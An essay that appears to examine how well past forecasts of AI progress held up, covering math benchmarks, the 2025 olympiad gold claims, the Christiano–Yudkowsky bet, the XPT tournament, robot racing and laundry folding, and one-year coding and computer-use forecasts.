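There is no official June 2025 result to compare with these. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on MATH on 29 June and still hadn't resolved the question that autumn. The same was true of its MMLU question. The last median forecast for MATH was 97.2%, and one developer had reported 97.3% on a 500-problem version.

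Scores this high can't separate good models from each other. On 500 problems, a model that scores 95% has a margin of error of about two points, so it might be no worse than one that scores 97%. MATH had reached this stage by the end of 2024, and MMLU at about the same time. In 2023, GPT-4 had already come within four points of the estimated expert score on MMLU. Late in 2024, Metaculus asked forecasters which lab's public model would lead on MMLU at the start of 2025. They gave OpenAI, which won, a 39% chance, Anthropic 32% and Google DeepMind 24%. Some of that uncertainty was about which lab would release a model next, but it is also consistent with the leading models having nearly equal scores.

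The testing company Vals AI now lists its version of MATH as archived. Researchers have moved to harder collections such as *MathNet* (2026), which has 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on it, and the older GPT-5 scored 69.3%.

### How wide the first forecast should have been

A commenter on Steinhardt's review of the first year thought the forecasters should have been much less certain. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, and scores were so low that the models may have been failing for one basic reason, such as weak arithmetic. If so, fixing that weakness would let them solve many problems at once. The commenter would have put the chance of a score as high as 80% by June 2022 at more than 5%, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

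The commenter cited LAMBADA, a test in which a program must supply the last word of a passage. The record rose 42 points within a year, from 7.3% in the original paper to 49%. The MATH record rose 43 points in about 16 months. Steinhardt also found that progress on older benchmarks often began with a large jump and then slowed.

A narrow forecast was more reasonable for the robustness benchmark, since many teams had already worked on it. MMLU fell between that benchmark and MATH. Its first score was better than MATH's, researchers had attempted it more times by 2022, and its record rose in smaller steps.

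*How predictable is language model benchmark performance* gives a more systematic reason for caution. Epoch AI predicted scores on many language tasks from the computing power used to train the models. The predictions were within 10% on more than half of the tasks but much further off on some. A forecaster predicting a single benchmark may not know whether it is one of the predictable ones.

A forecast could be wide and still have a low median. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster in August 2021 gave a 60% chance that nobody would publish a serious attempt on MATH in time, which would leave the record between 7% and 15%, and spread the other 40% evenly over scores from 15% to 65%. Her median would have been about 14%, close to the crowd's 12.7%, but she would have given a 12% chance to a score above 50%.

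A wide forecast scores worse when there is no large jump. On the yes-or-no question of whether the record would pass 50%, her forecast of 12% gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.77 if it does and 0.014 if it doesn't. A forecast of 1% gets 0.98 and 0.0001. Hers does better on average only if jumps like this happen more than 6.5% of the time. MATH and LAMBADA can't show how often they happen, because people remember the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly. The commenter suggested plotting the early scores from many benchmarks, which would show how common these jumps are if the collection included benchmarks on which scores stayed low.

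## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The question of whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) seems easy to settle. The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six new problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and experienced judges mark the proofs. About half the contestants win medals and about 8% win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

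Two companies announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Some forecasting questions about the event then resolved Yes and others stayed open because their resolution rules differed.

### Rules for a machine

The strictest rules come from the *IMO Grand Challenge*, a proposal by researchers for an AI to win gold. The AI would receive each problem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It would have to answer with a Lean proof that could be checked within ten minutes. Partial solutions would earn no marks. The AI would have the same time as the students and no internet access, but could use any amount of computing power. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

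Computer-checked proofs leave nothing for judges to argue about, and the early release stops anyone from adjusting the program after seeing the problems. But the rules also make the answer depend on more than mathematical ability, because a lab with a program that could win gold might not care about Lean or might not want to release its program.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also requires the AI to be open source. A commenter under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes part of the resolution criteria, which require a gold-level result on the most recent olympiad at the time. This prevents a system from qualifying on problems whose solutions it has already seen. The commenter thought training on older olympiads should be allowed, since all the students practise on them. The two bettors used similar terms but dropped the open-source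 condition, and they named a third person to settle any dispute.

The AIMO Prize is a $10 million fund launched in November 2023. Unlike the Grand Challenge, it requires models to read the problems in the same format as students and write proofs that an expert panel can mark. Winners must still share their work publicly.

Other questions had easier conditions. The prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* let the AI work in Lean or ordinary language, kept the students' time limits, and required a reliable published report within a month of the 2025 contest. At one point its traders put the chance at 52%. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the year AI would win gold, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

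### From silver to gold

Google DeepMind (2024) announced a silver-level result in July 2024. Its programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former olympiad gold medallists, marked the solutions by the contest's rules.

The programs had far more time than the students. DeepMind acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, that they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. So even with a perfect score, they would not have met the Grand Challenge's time limit.

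On 19 July 2025, just after the closing ceremony of that year's olympiad, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. According to his statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Wei estimated that the best human solvers need about 100 minutes for an olympiad problem and one minute for a problem from the MATH benchmark.

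Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of its Gemini model. This time, olympiad coordinators marked the answers by the criteria they used for students, according to the company's announcement as reprinted by IT-Online. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

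OpenAI's score had no such confirmation. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that Google's team had taken part officially and OpenAI's had not, and Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reported that a Google DeepMind researcher was among those questioning the claim. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* called both companies' medals unofficial. Dolinar vouched only for Google's score and the quality of its proofs, so claims about how the model produced them still depend on Google's own account.

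Neither company used Lean. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the organisers had offered a Lean version about two months earlier, but OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language. The Grand Challenge's rules called for Lean so that the scoring would be unambiguous, and the 2025 results showed a model could reach gold level without it.

### One event, several answers

| Question | Conditions that mattered | Answer after July 2025 |
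|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean proofs; open source before the contest | Not met |
| Metaculus (2021) | Open source; most recent olympiad | Still open in late 2025 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI wins gold | Counted as achieved in July 2025 |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts | AI built before the contest; students' time limits | Yes |

On the day of Google's announcement, Lean users argued about the Grand Challenge in the discussion *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, Xu and Ad Astra, 2025). One suggested that the challenge's committee might relax the open-source rule, and perhaps the Lean rule too, now that the olympiad's judges had verified a result. Kunvar Thaman objected that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician behind the challenge, wanted to promote open-source methods and programs that check proofs, and said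 the challenge was "absolutely" meant to demand both. On that reading, the answer of No is correct, but a forecaster can learn from it mainly about the companies' choice of methods and very little about their models' mathematical ability.

Even a simply worded question could be ambiguous because of who judged it. The question in Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* was only whether an AI had won gold before 2026, but Kalshi named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the firm behind the AIMO Prize, as the sources that would verify the outcome. Both had stricter rules of their own, so a trader had to guess whether they would apply those rules or simply report the news.

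Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* requires only that the public can use the model, not that they can download it. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang reported gold-level results with three such models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, using a procedure that made each model check and revise its own proofs. They argue that models released before the contest couldn't have seen the problems, but GPT-5 came out afterward, in August 2025. Whoever resolves the question would also have to decide whether to credit the gold to the model alone or to the model and the procedure together.

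By late 2025, 296 people had made forecasts on the open-source question, and their estimate was 15 August 2026, the month after the 2026 olympiad. Because the question required a gold-level score on the most recent contest, an open system could qualify with the 2025 problems only until the 2026 olympiad, after which it would need to use the new ones.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

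Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI progress to be fairly smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it could be sudden and hard to foresee. In November 2021 they looked for a near-term event to which they gave different probabilities, and the one they found was an AI winning gold at the olympiad.

Metaculus forecasters gave about an 8% chance of an AI meeting the Grand Challenge by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled this to at least 16%. He then noticed that the challenge required the AI to be open source, which he thought a foolish obstacle, and said his forecast was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, Christiano settled on an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He gave only a 4% chance of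 an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6. Christiano published the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in what AI can do, would go from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also suspect that his forecasts in general were too narrow.

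Christiano measured the credit each man would earn in bits. A man earns one bit if he gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. With a gold, Yudkowsky would get log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. Without a gold, Christiano would get log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that observers who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano basically agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

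He thought a gold would be little evidence about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky over intelligence, because both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It wouldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also wouldn't test whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, because few people had invested in theorem-proving. A silver or bronze would change nothing, and he put the chance of either at perhaps 20%.

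Yudkowsky gave the bet less weight. He had said that doubling a crowd's forecast would be only a little progress towards learning whose judgement to trust. Under Christiano's post, he stressed that they had turned to the olympiad only after he had listed several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. These included two that nobody could check soon: the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ended, and somebody spending 10 trillion dollars to train a single model.

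The silver-level result of 2024 did not count under Christiano's rules. After the gold-level results of 2025, a market on the bet resolved Yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome although the systems were closed and hadn't used Lean. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he had worried about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year, but the results came early enough to meet either one.

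Yudkowsky won, though at 16% he too thought the event unlikely. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both much worse than the score a 50% forecast would have given.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that five solved problems were just enough for gold. With one point fewer, the systems would have won silver, and Christiano would have learned nothing by his own rules. The problem that both systems missed was much harder than anything an AI had solved before. Christiano had said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction, but by less. A commenter with experience on an olympiad jury had warned him that winning gold and solving the hardest problem were very different for a machine. In 2015, for example, a program built for the purpose might have scored 35 points without being remotely able to solve the last problem.

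Epoch AI concluded that the medals were little evidence of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Someone following AI closely in June 2025 therefore had good reason not to be surprised. This doesn't vindicate anyone who gave the event an 8% chance in 2022, because it was only between then and June 2025 that AI systems gained the abilities that made the gold unsurprising.

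People who accept the result still disagree about how much it implies about AI's ability to do other kinds of work. In the discussion of the 500-dollar bet, Christiano wrote that olympiad problems are significantly easier than scientific research but not very far from it. Others replied that mathematics is unusually easy for a computer to practise because proof-checking software can check its attempts, so a program might master mathematics and remain incompetent at most other things. Their argument would have been stronger if a specialised program had won gold. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI claimed that its model used only general-purpose techniques and wasn't made for the olympiad.

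### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger group forecast the same event between June and October 2022, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how they worked through four stages, partly in teams, and revised their forecasts as they argued. The organisers rewarded persuasive written explanations as well as accuracy. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

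Most of the tournament's 172 questions were about threats to humanity, some as far off as 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the next few years well also hold particular views about distant risks. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

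The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI. QuALITY is a test of questions about long passages.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. In Christiano's units, the experts beat the superforecasters by log₂(8.6/2.3), or 1.9 bits, on the olympiad question alone, nearly twice Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano. But the experts' figures may come from very few people. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered one of the tournament's questions about general AI and nine answered another. If as few answered the olympiad question, one or two people could have changed the result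 considerably.

The experts' advantage disappeared when all 38 questions were counted. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts did worse than superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Experts also expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected most technologies to advance quickly, which happened to be right for language models but wrong for hydrogen.

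Expertise of some kind did matter. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the third percentile would be. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the first, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the second. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple methods do well on both. The olympiad question was different because assuming no change would have meant predicting no gold, and since no AI had won gold before, forecasters had no series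 of results to extend.

The organisers found almost no correlation between how accurately people forecast the near future and how dangerous they thought AI or nuclear war would be in the long run. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Still, the results don't support anyone's claim that the better forecasters share their view of long-run risk.

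### Four questions about one trend

The four AI results look like overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters if each counts separately. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four things would happen, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts. On these figures, an observer who started out trusting the groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

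Multiplying is only right if the events are independent, and these weren't. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and then won the gold. Suppose all four events depended only on how fast language models improved, and any pace fast enough for the gold was also fast enough for the other three. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

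The truth is between these extremes, probably much nearer the second. Four questions of this kind can show that both groups underestimated language models between 2022 and 2025, superforecasters more so, but not that either group would underestimate progress in another part of AI. Steinhardt's forecasters, for instance, underestimated progress on language but overestimated it on robustness.

These results also don't show whose long-range forecasts to believe. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, a disagreement similar to the one over the olympiad.

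## Robotics: running a race and folding laundry

The olympiad had official judges, a clock and the same six problems for everyone. Physical tasks often have none of these, which makes it harder to tell when a robot has done one. AI Impacts' 2016 list includes two that seem easy to judge. One is for a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners" in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. The other is for a robot to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

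### What researchers expected

In the 2016 survey, only 28 people gave dates for the race and 30 for the laundry. Grace and colleagues combined their answers into medians of 11.8 years for the race and 5.6 years for the laundry, which correspond to early 2028 and early 2022. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, graded the survey in a 2023 blog post and listed the median raw answers of the people who were asked for years.

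| Forecast | Race | Laundry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance, 2016, everyone | 2028 | 2022 |
| 10% chance, 2016, people asked for years | 2021 | 2018 |
| 50% chance, 2016, people asked for years | 2026 | End of 2021 |
| 90% chance, 2016, people asked for years | 2036 | 2026 |
| 50% chance, 2023, everyone | By 2033 | By 2033 |

A chart in the appendix to Grace and colleagues' second paper shows that respondents in 2023 still expected robots to fold laundry before they won the race. But they had become more optimistic about running. Among people who named years, the answers for the race fell by 3.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.8). The answers for laundry fell by only 0.7 years, with an interval from a 3.4-year rise to a 4.7-year fall.

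Graders need the original wording of these forecasts because the short versions change the tasks. Alexander's table has robots folding laundry "as well as the best humans", which is harder than the original task of matching the median shop employee. The Rethink Priorities table has "Beat a human in a 5km race", which is far easier than the original task of beating the fastest runners in the world.

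### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, took the time from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The robot ran for the phone maker Honor and navigated autonomously. It finished far ahead of the fastest person in the race and beat Jacob Kiplimo's world record of 57:20.

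The survey asked about 5 kilometres, but the robot ran a half-marathon (21.0975 kilometres) in 3,026 seconds, or about 143 seconds per kilometre. At that average pace, it would have run 5 kilometres in 11:57, which is 52 seconds faster than Berihu Aregawi's 12:49, a road record he set in 2021.

People run faster over shorter distances, so the robot's lead shrinks from 12% over the half-marathon to about 7% over 5 kilometres, which is still a large margin for a race.

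Even if its pace varied, the robot must have run at least one 5-kilometre stretch faster than 12:49. The course contains four 5-kilometre stretches, with about 1.1 kilometres left over. If each of the four had taken 12:49 or longer, together they would have taken at least 51:16, which is longer than the robot took for the whole race. WAM gives the distance as "roughly" 21 kilometres, but the course would have to be 1.4 kilometres too short for the robot's average pace to be as slow as Aregawi's.

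The race conditions are a better reason for doubt. The course was closed, the robots ran in separate lanes from the humans, and some of the other robots were remotely controlled. It also matters whether robots that fell could get help.

The closed course is the weakest objection, since organisers also close the streets for human road races, including record-setting ones. Separate lanes matter more, because a robot with its own lane doesn't need to weave through a crowd or avoid someone who stops in front of it. Readers may disagree about whether "a race through city streets" includes these skills. The fastest human runners usually have clear road ahead of them, so a record attempt hardly tests these skills in people either.

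Help getting up after a fall may be the only reason a robot finishes the race, though it can't explain a fast time if the clock keeps running. A strict question would rule out this help, because a robot that needs someone to pick it up can't run through a city alone.

The winning robot navigated for itself, so remote control would matter only if someone claimed a Yes based on another entrant. The survey question was about AI, but its wording requires only a bipedal robot body and doesn't specify who steers. Even when a person steers remotely, the robot's software has to keep it upright at 25 kilometres an hour. That person contributes much less than someone who guides a robot's hands through folding a shirt.

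The robot didn't race the fastest runners over 5 kilometres, so the task hasn't been done exactly as described. But AI Impacts asked when the task would be feasible, and it very probably already is. If the Beijing run is good enough, the task was feasible by about the spring of 2025, because a company that started then would have done it within the year that the survey allowed. That is nearly three years before the survey's median date.

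Robots soon beat people over a much shorter distance. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports a time of 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing on 25 August, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. The previous robot record, 9.39 seconds, was three days old. The robot averaged more than 40 kilometres an hour, much faster than a 5-kilometre record requires, but the sprint doesn't show that robots could keep up that speed.

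The sprinting robot stopped by hitting a padded barrier at the finish line and fell over with sparks coming from its waist. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone because balance, impacts and mechanical strength all become harder to manage at speed. He also thought the fall raised harder and more useful questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. Unlike a sprint on a straight track with a padded wall, a race on open streets would test all three abilities.

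### Folding laundry

The laundry task has no endpoint as clear as a race's finish line. Its wording sets standards for quality and speed but doesn't say which garments the robot must fold or where.

Sunday, a company developing a household robot, reports that its robot succeeds in 99.1% of folds and takes a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds. Both figures are the company's own claims, so they are weaker evidence than a time from a public race.

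The quality implied by the 99.1% depends on what Sunday counts as a success. A household might accept any flat bundle that fits in a drawer, but a shop employee has to make each jumper match the others on the shelf. The number of attempts also matters. One failure in 110 folds and ten failures in 1,100 both give 99.1%, but the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 95% in the first case and is unlikely to be below 98% in the second.

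Small failure rates also add up. If each fold succeeds 99.1% of the time and failures are independent, the robot has a 76% chance of folding a basket of 30 garments without a mistake. Folding the basket would take about 66 minutes.

The claim falls short of the survey's standard on speed. At 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, a robot folds 27 garments an hour. It matches the median shop employee only if she takes at least that long, which seems very unlikely for someone who folds clothes for a living. If she takes 30 seconds (an assumed figure), the robot takes more than four times as long. Settling this would require timing employees on the same garments.

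A median also gives little information about the slowest folds. If a robot takes 2:13 for nine folds out of ten and gets stuck for ten minutes on the tenth, its median is still 2:13, but its average is about three minutes. The average determines how long a whole basket takes.

Neither of Sunday's figures shows how many kinds of garment the robot can handle. A towel is easier to fold than most clothes because it is a rectangle and looks much the same from either side, whereas a shirt may arrive with one sleeve inside out and a hooded jumper is thick at one end. "Laundry" ordinarily includes all of these, but a company can choose to test its robot on the easiest. The comparison with a shop employee helps a little, since her job is to fold whatever the shop sells.

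It also makes the task easier in one respect, because the employee works at a familiar table with clean stock that she has folded many times before. A robot fixed to a bench in a shop could therefore meet the 2016 standard. People who want a household robot also need it to work in unfamiliar homes, but no respondent was asked to forecast that.

Judging by Sunday's claim, its robot is still too slow to meet the laundry task, even if the rest of the claim is true. It is less clear whether the task is feasible, which depends on whether a rich lab could make the robot several times faster within a year. The researchers in the 2016 survey nevertheless got the order wrong, since they expected laundry about six years before the race, and the race came first.

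### How the two forecasts score

In February 2023 Rethink Priorities judged that neither task had been done. It used respondents' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, allowing one more year for a lab to do the task and announce it. It then rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability on the survey form. This made the laundry forecast 50% and the race forecast 10%, so their Brier scores were 0.25 and 0.01.

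The average for all 32 tasks was 0.21, and it would have been worse if respondents had put every date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer. The dates looked about right overall because some errors offset others. The author thought AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

The same method gives different results for the ten-year forecasts. The laundry forecast rises to 90% by mid-2026 and the race forecast to 50%. If robots still can't fold laundry at shop speed by mid-2027, which allows for the extra year, the laundry forecast will score 0.81. The race forecast scores 0.25 however the question is resolved. Respondents named almost the exact year of the Beijing run, but they spread their probability too widely to get credit for it.

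### Tests of many chores

A robot that does one chore well may do poorly at another. BEHAVIOR-1K, a Stanford University benchmark, covers 1,000 household activities in simulated homes. Stanford's 2026 report on the state of AI gives a full-task success rate of 12.4% on the benchmark.

Full-task success is a harsh measure because a robot that completes nine steps out of ten gets no credit. If a robot has an 81% chance of completing each step of a ten-step chore, it finishes the whole chore only about 12% of the time, so a robot that does most things right can still score low. But someone who wants the dishwasher loaded may also consider a half-loaded one a failure.

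Physical Intelligence's eleven successes on Holson's fifteen household challenges, which he graded by difficulty, seem more encouraging than the BEHAVIOR-1K result, but the two are compatible. BEHAVIOR-1K measures how often a robot succeeds, while Holson's challenges each require only one success. A robot that succeeds 12.4% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Physical Intelligence may well have needed far fewer attempts, but a list of completed challenges doesn't show how many.

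The fifteen challenges were also public, so a company could practise each one. Practice is fair in a test of whether a robot can learn to open a door with a key at all, but it makes the results much less informative about chores nobody prepared the robot for. A success rate on unfamiliar chores, even simulated ones, is more useful for forecasting household robots. Cloth, water and worn door locks are hard to simulate, so a high score in simulation would still need confirming with a real robot.

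The World Humanoid Robot Games may help with this. ABC News reports that they included household tasks, hotel services and emergency response, as well as races and ballroom dancing. More than 2,000 robots took part in 51 events. But that week, China's official *People's Daily* described housekeeping and caregiving robots as still in the "pilot and validation phase".

### Why robot claims are hard to check

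Most of the evidence about a laundry-folding robot comes from the company that built it, because the tests are hard for others to repeat. They would need the robot, the same garments and someone to put the garments back in a heap. At Sunday's reported speed, 100 folds take about 3 hours and 42 minutes, not counting resets. By contrast, other people can often check a lab's score on a language benchmark by running the same questions through the same model and having a program mark the answers.

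Companies usually show robots folding laundry in videos they have chosen to publish. A clip of one perfect fold proves that the robot can do it once, but it isn't evidence of a success rate unless the company also shows the failures. Cuts and sped-up footage also make it harder to judge how long the job took.

A video also can't rule out teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. In some intermediate cases, the robot works alone until it gets stuck, and then a person takes over for a few seconds. A forecasting question about AI needs a rule on whether such a fold counts, because the person may be solving exactly the part that the robot can't.

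Independent tests tend to be short because they are expensive, and short tests can't establish high reliability. If a robot folds 20 garments out of 20 correctly in front of a journalist, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean misfolding four or five garments in every 30.

The Beijing race avoided several of these problems. It was held in public, over a distance the organisers had set in advance, and it produced one number that could be compared with decades of human records. No such records exist for folding laundry, so a question writer has to create the human standard as well as the test.

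### A better laundry question

The question could read: "Before 1 January 2029, will a robot fold 100 garments as fast as the median clothing-store employee, with at least 95 of them good enough to display in a shop?" It would resolve Yes only after a test with these rules:

- **Garments.** The witness buys 30 T-shirts, 20 button-up shirts, 20 pairs of trousers, 15 jumpers and 15 hooded tops, in sizes from child to extra large. The developer doesn't see them beforehand. They come out of a dryer in a heap, and some are inside out.
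- **Places.** The robot folds 20 garments in each of five homes that neither it nor its developer has visited. The developer has 30 minutes to set it up in each.
- **Trials.** The robot gets one attempt at each garment, and all 100 count. A garment that it drops and picks up again is still the same attempt.
- **Time limit.** Twenty employees with at least six months' experience each fold the same 100 garments. The robot's total time, including pauses and retries, can't exceed their median total.
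- **Quality.** Three shop managers look at photographs of the folded garments without knowing who folded them. A garment passes if at least two would display it.
- **Human help.** Nobody touches or steers the robot while the clock runs. It works without a network connection, or with one that the witness monitors.
- **Witness.** A university laboratory with no financial tie to the developer runs the test and publishes uncut video of every fold. The forecasting platform names the laboratory before the question opens.

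The pass mark of 95 separates good robots from mediocre ones fairly well. A robot that produces an acceptable fold 90% of the time has only about a 6% chance of passing, while one with a true success rate of 99.1% would almost certainly pass. Requiring the robot to match the median employee's number of acceptable folds would be closer to the 2016 wording, but a robot exactly as good as that employee could easily fail by bad luck.

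The five homes make this harder than the original task. Someone who only wants to grade the 2016 forecasts should use one shop table instead and keep the other rules. A robot that folds only towels would not count as a Yes under either version.

The rules also have to cover what happens if nobody runs the test. Resolving the question as No would turn it into a forecast of whether developers take part. Cancelling it is better, but developers will volunteer mainly when they expect to pass. Forecasters would then be estimating how a confident developer's robot would do, and their probability would be too high for robots in general. The platform could reduce this bias by buying or renting the leading robots, once companies sell them, and testing them whether or not their makers agree.

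## One-year forecasts of coding, computer use and security

Testing AI on a computer is much cheaper than testing a robot in five strangers' homes, so forecasters have many more software scores than robot scores to predict. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. Five questions were about benchmarks, and the others were about OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangers, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology.

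### Who took part

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) received 421 responses to their *AI 2025 Forecasts* survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They advertised it on X, on a mailing list and through their own networks, so the respondents selected themselves. Epoch AI later analysed the results and found that 73% of respondents claimed some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

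Half of the respondents to Binksmith and colleagues' survey expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave 2047. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because Binksmith and colleagues asked only about "cognitive" tasks and AI Impacts included physical ones.

### Five benchmark forecasts

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained it.

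| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath come from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the records were 55% and 2%, respectively. The other three starting scores come from older systems.

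RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. Leaving the starting code unchanged scores 0, and matching an expert's reference solution scores 1. Among skilled engineers given eight hours, the median score was 0.66 and the 90th percentile was 1.22. The forecast of 1.1 therefore meant AI would go from roughly the middle of this group to near the top in a year. The outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher had they been tested.

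SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and a model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests. The fastest professional team took two minutes on the easiest and almost 25 hours on the hardest. OSWorld tests everyday computer work, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. FrontierMath has several hundred difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

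Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly what good calibration requires. The OSWorld figure may be slightly out of date, because Epoch AI later raised that outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. Steinhardt's forecasters had done much worse on language models in 2022. But the 81% is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the hundreds of intervals cover only five related outcomes.

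Other groups still underestimated progress on similar questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was that AI would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. AI Digest's respondents may forecast such questions better because they follow AI closely, but the two surveys asked about different benchmarks.

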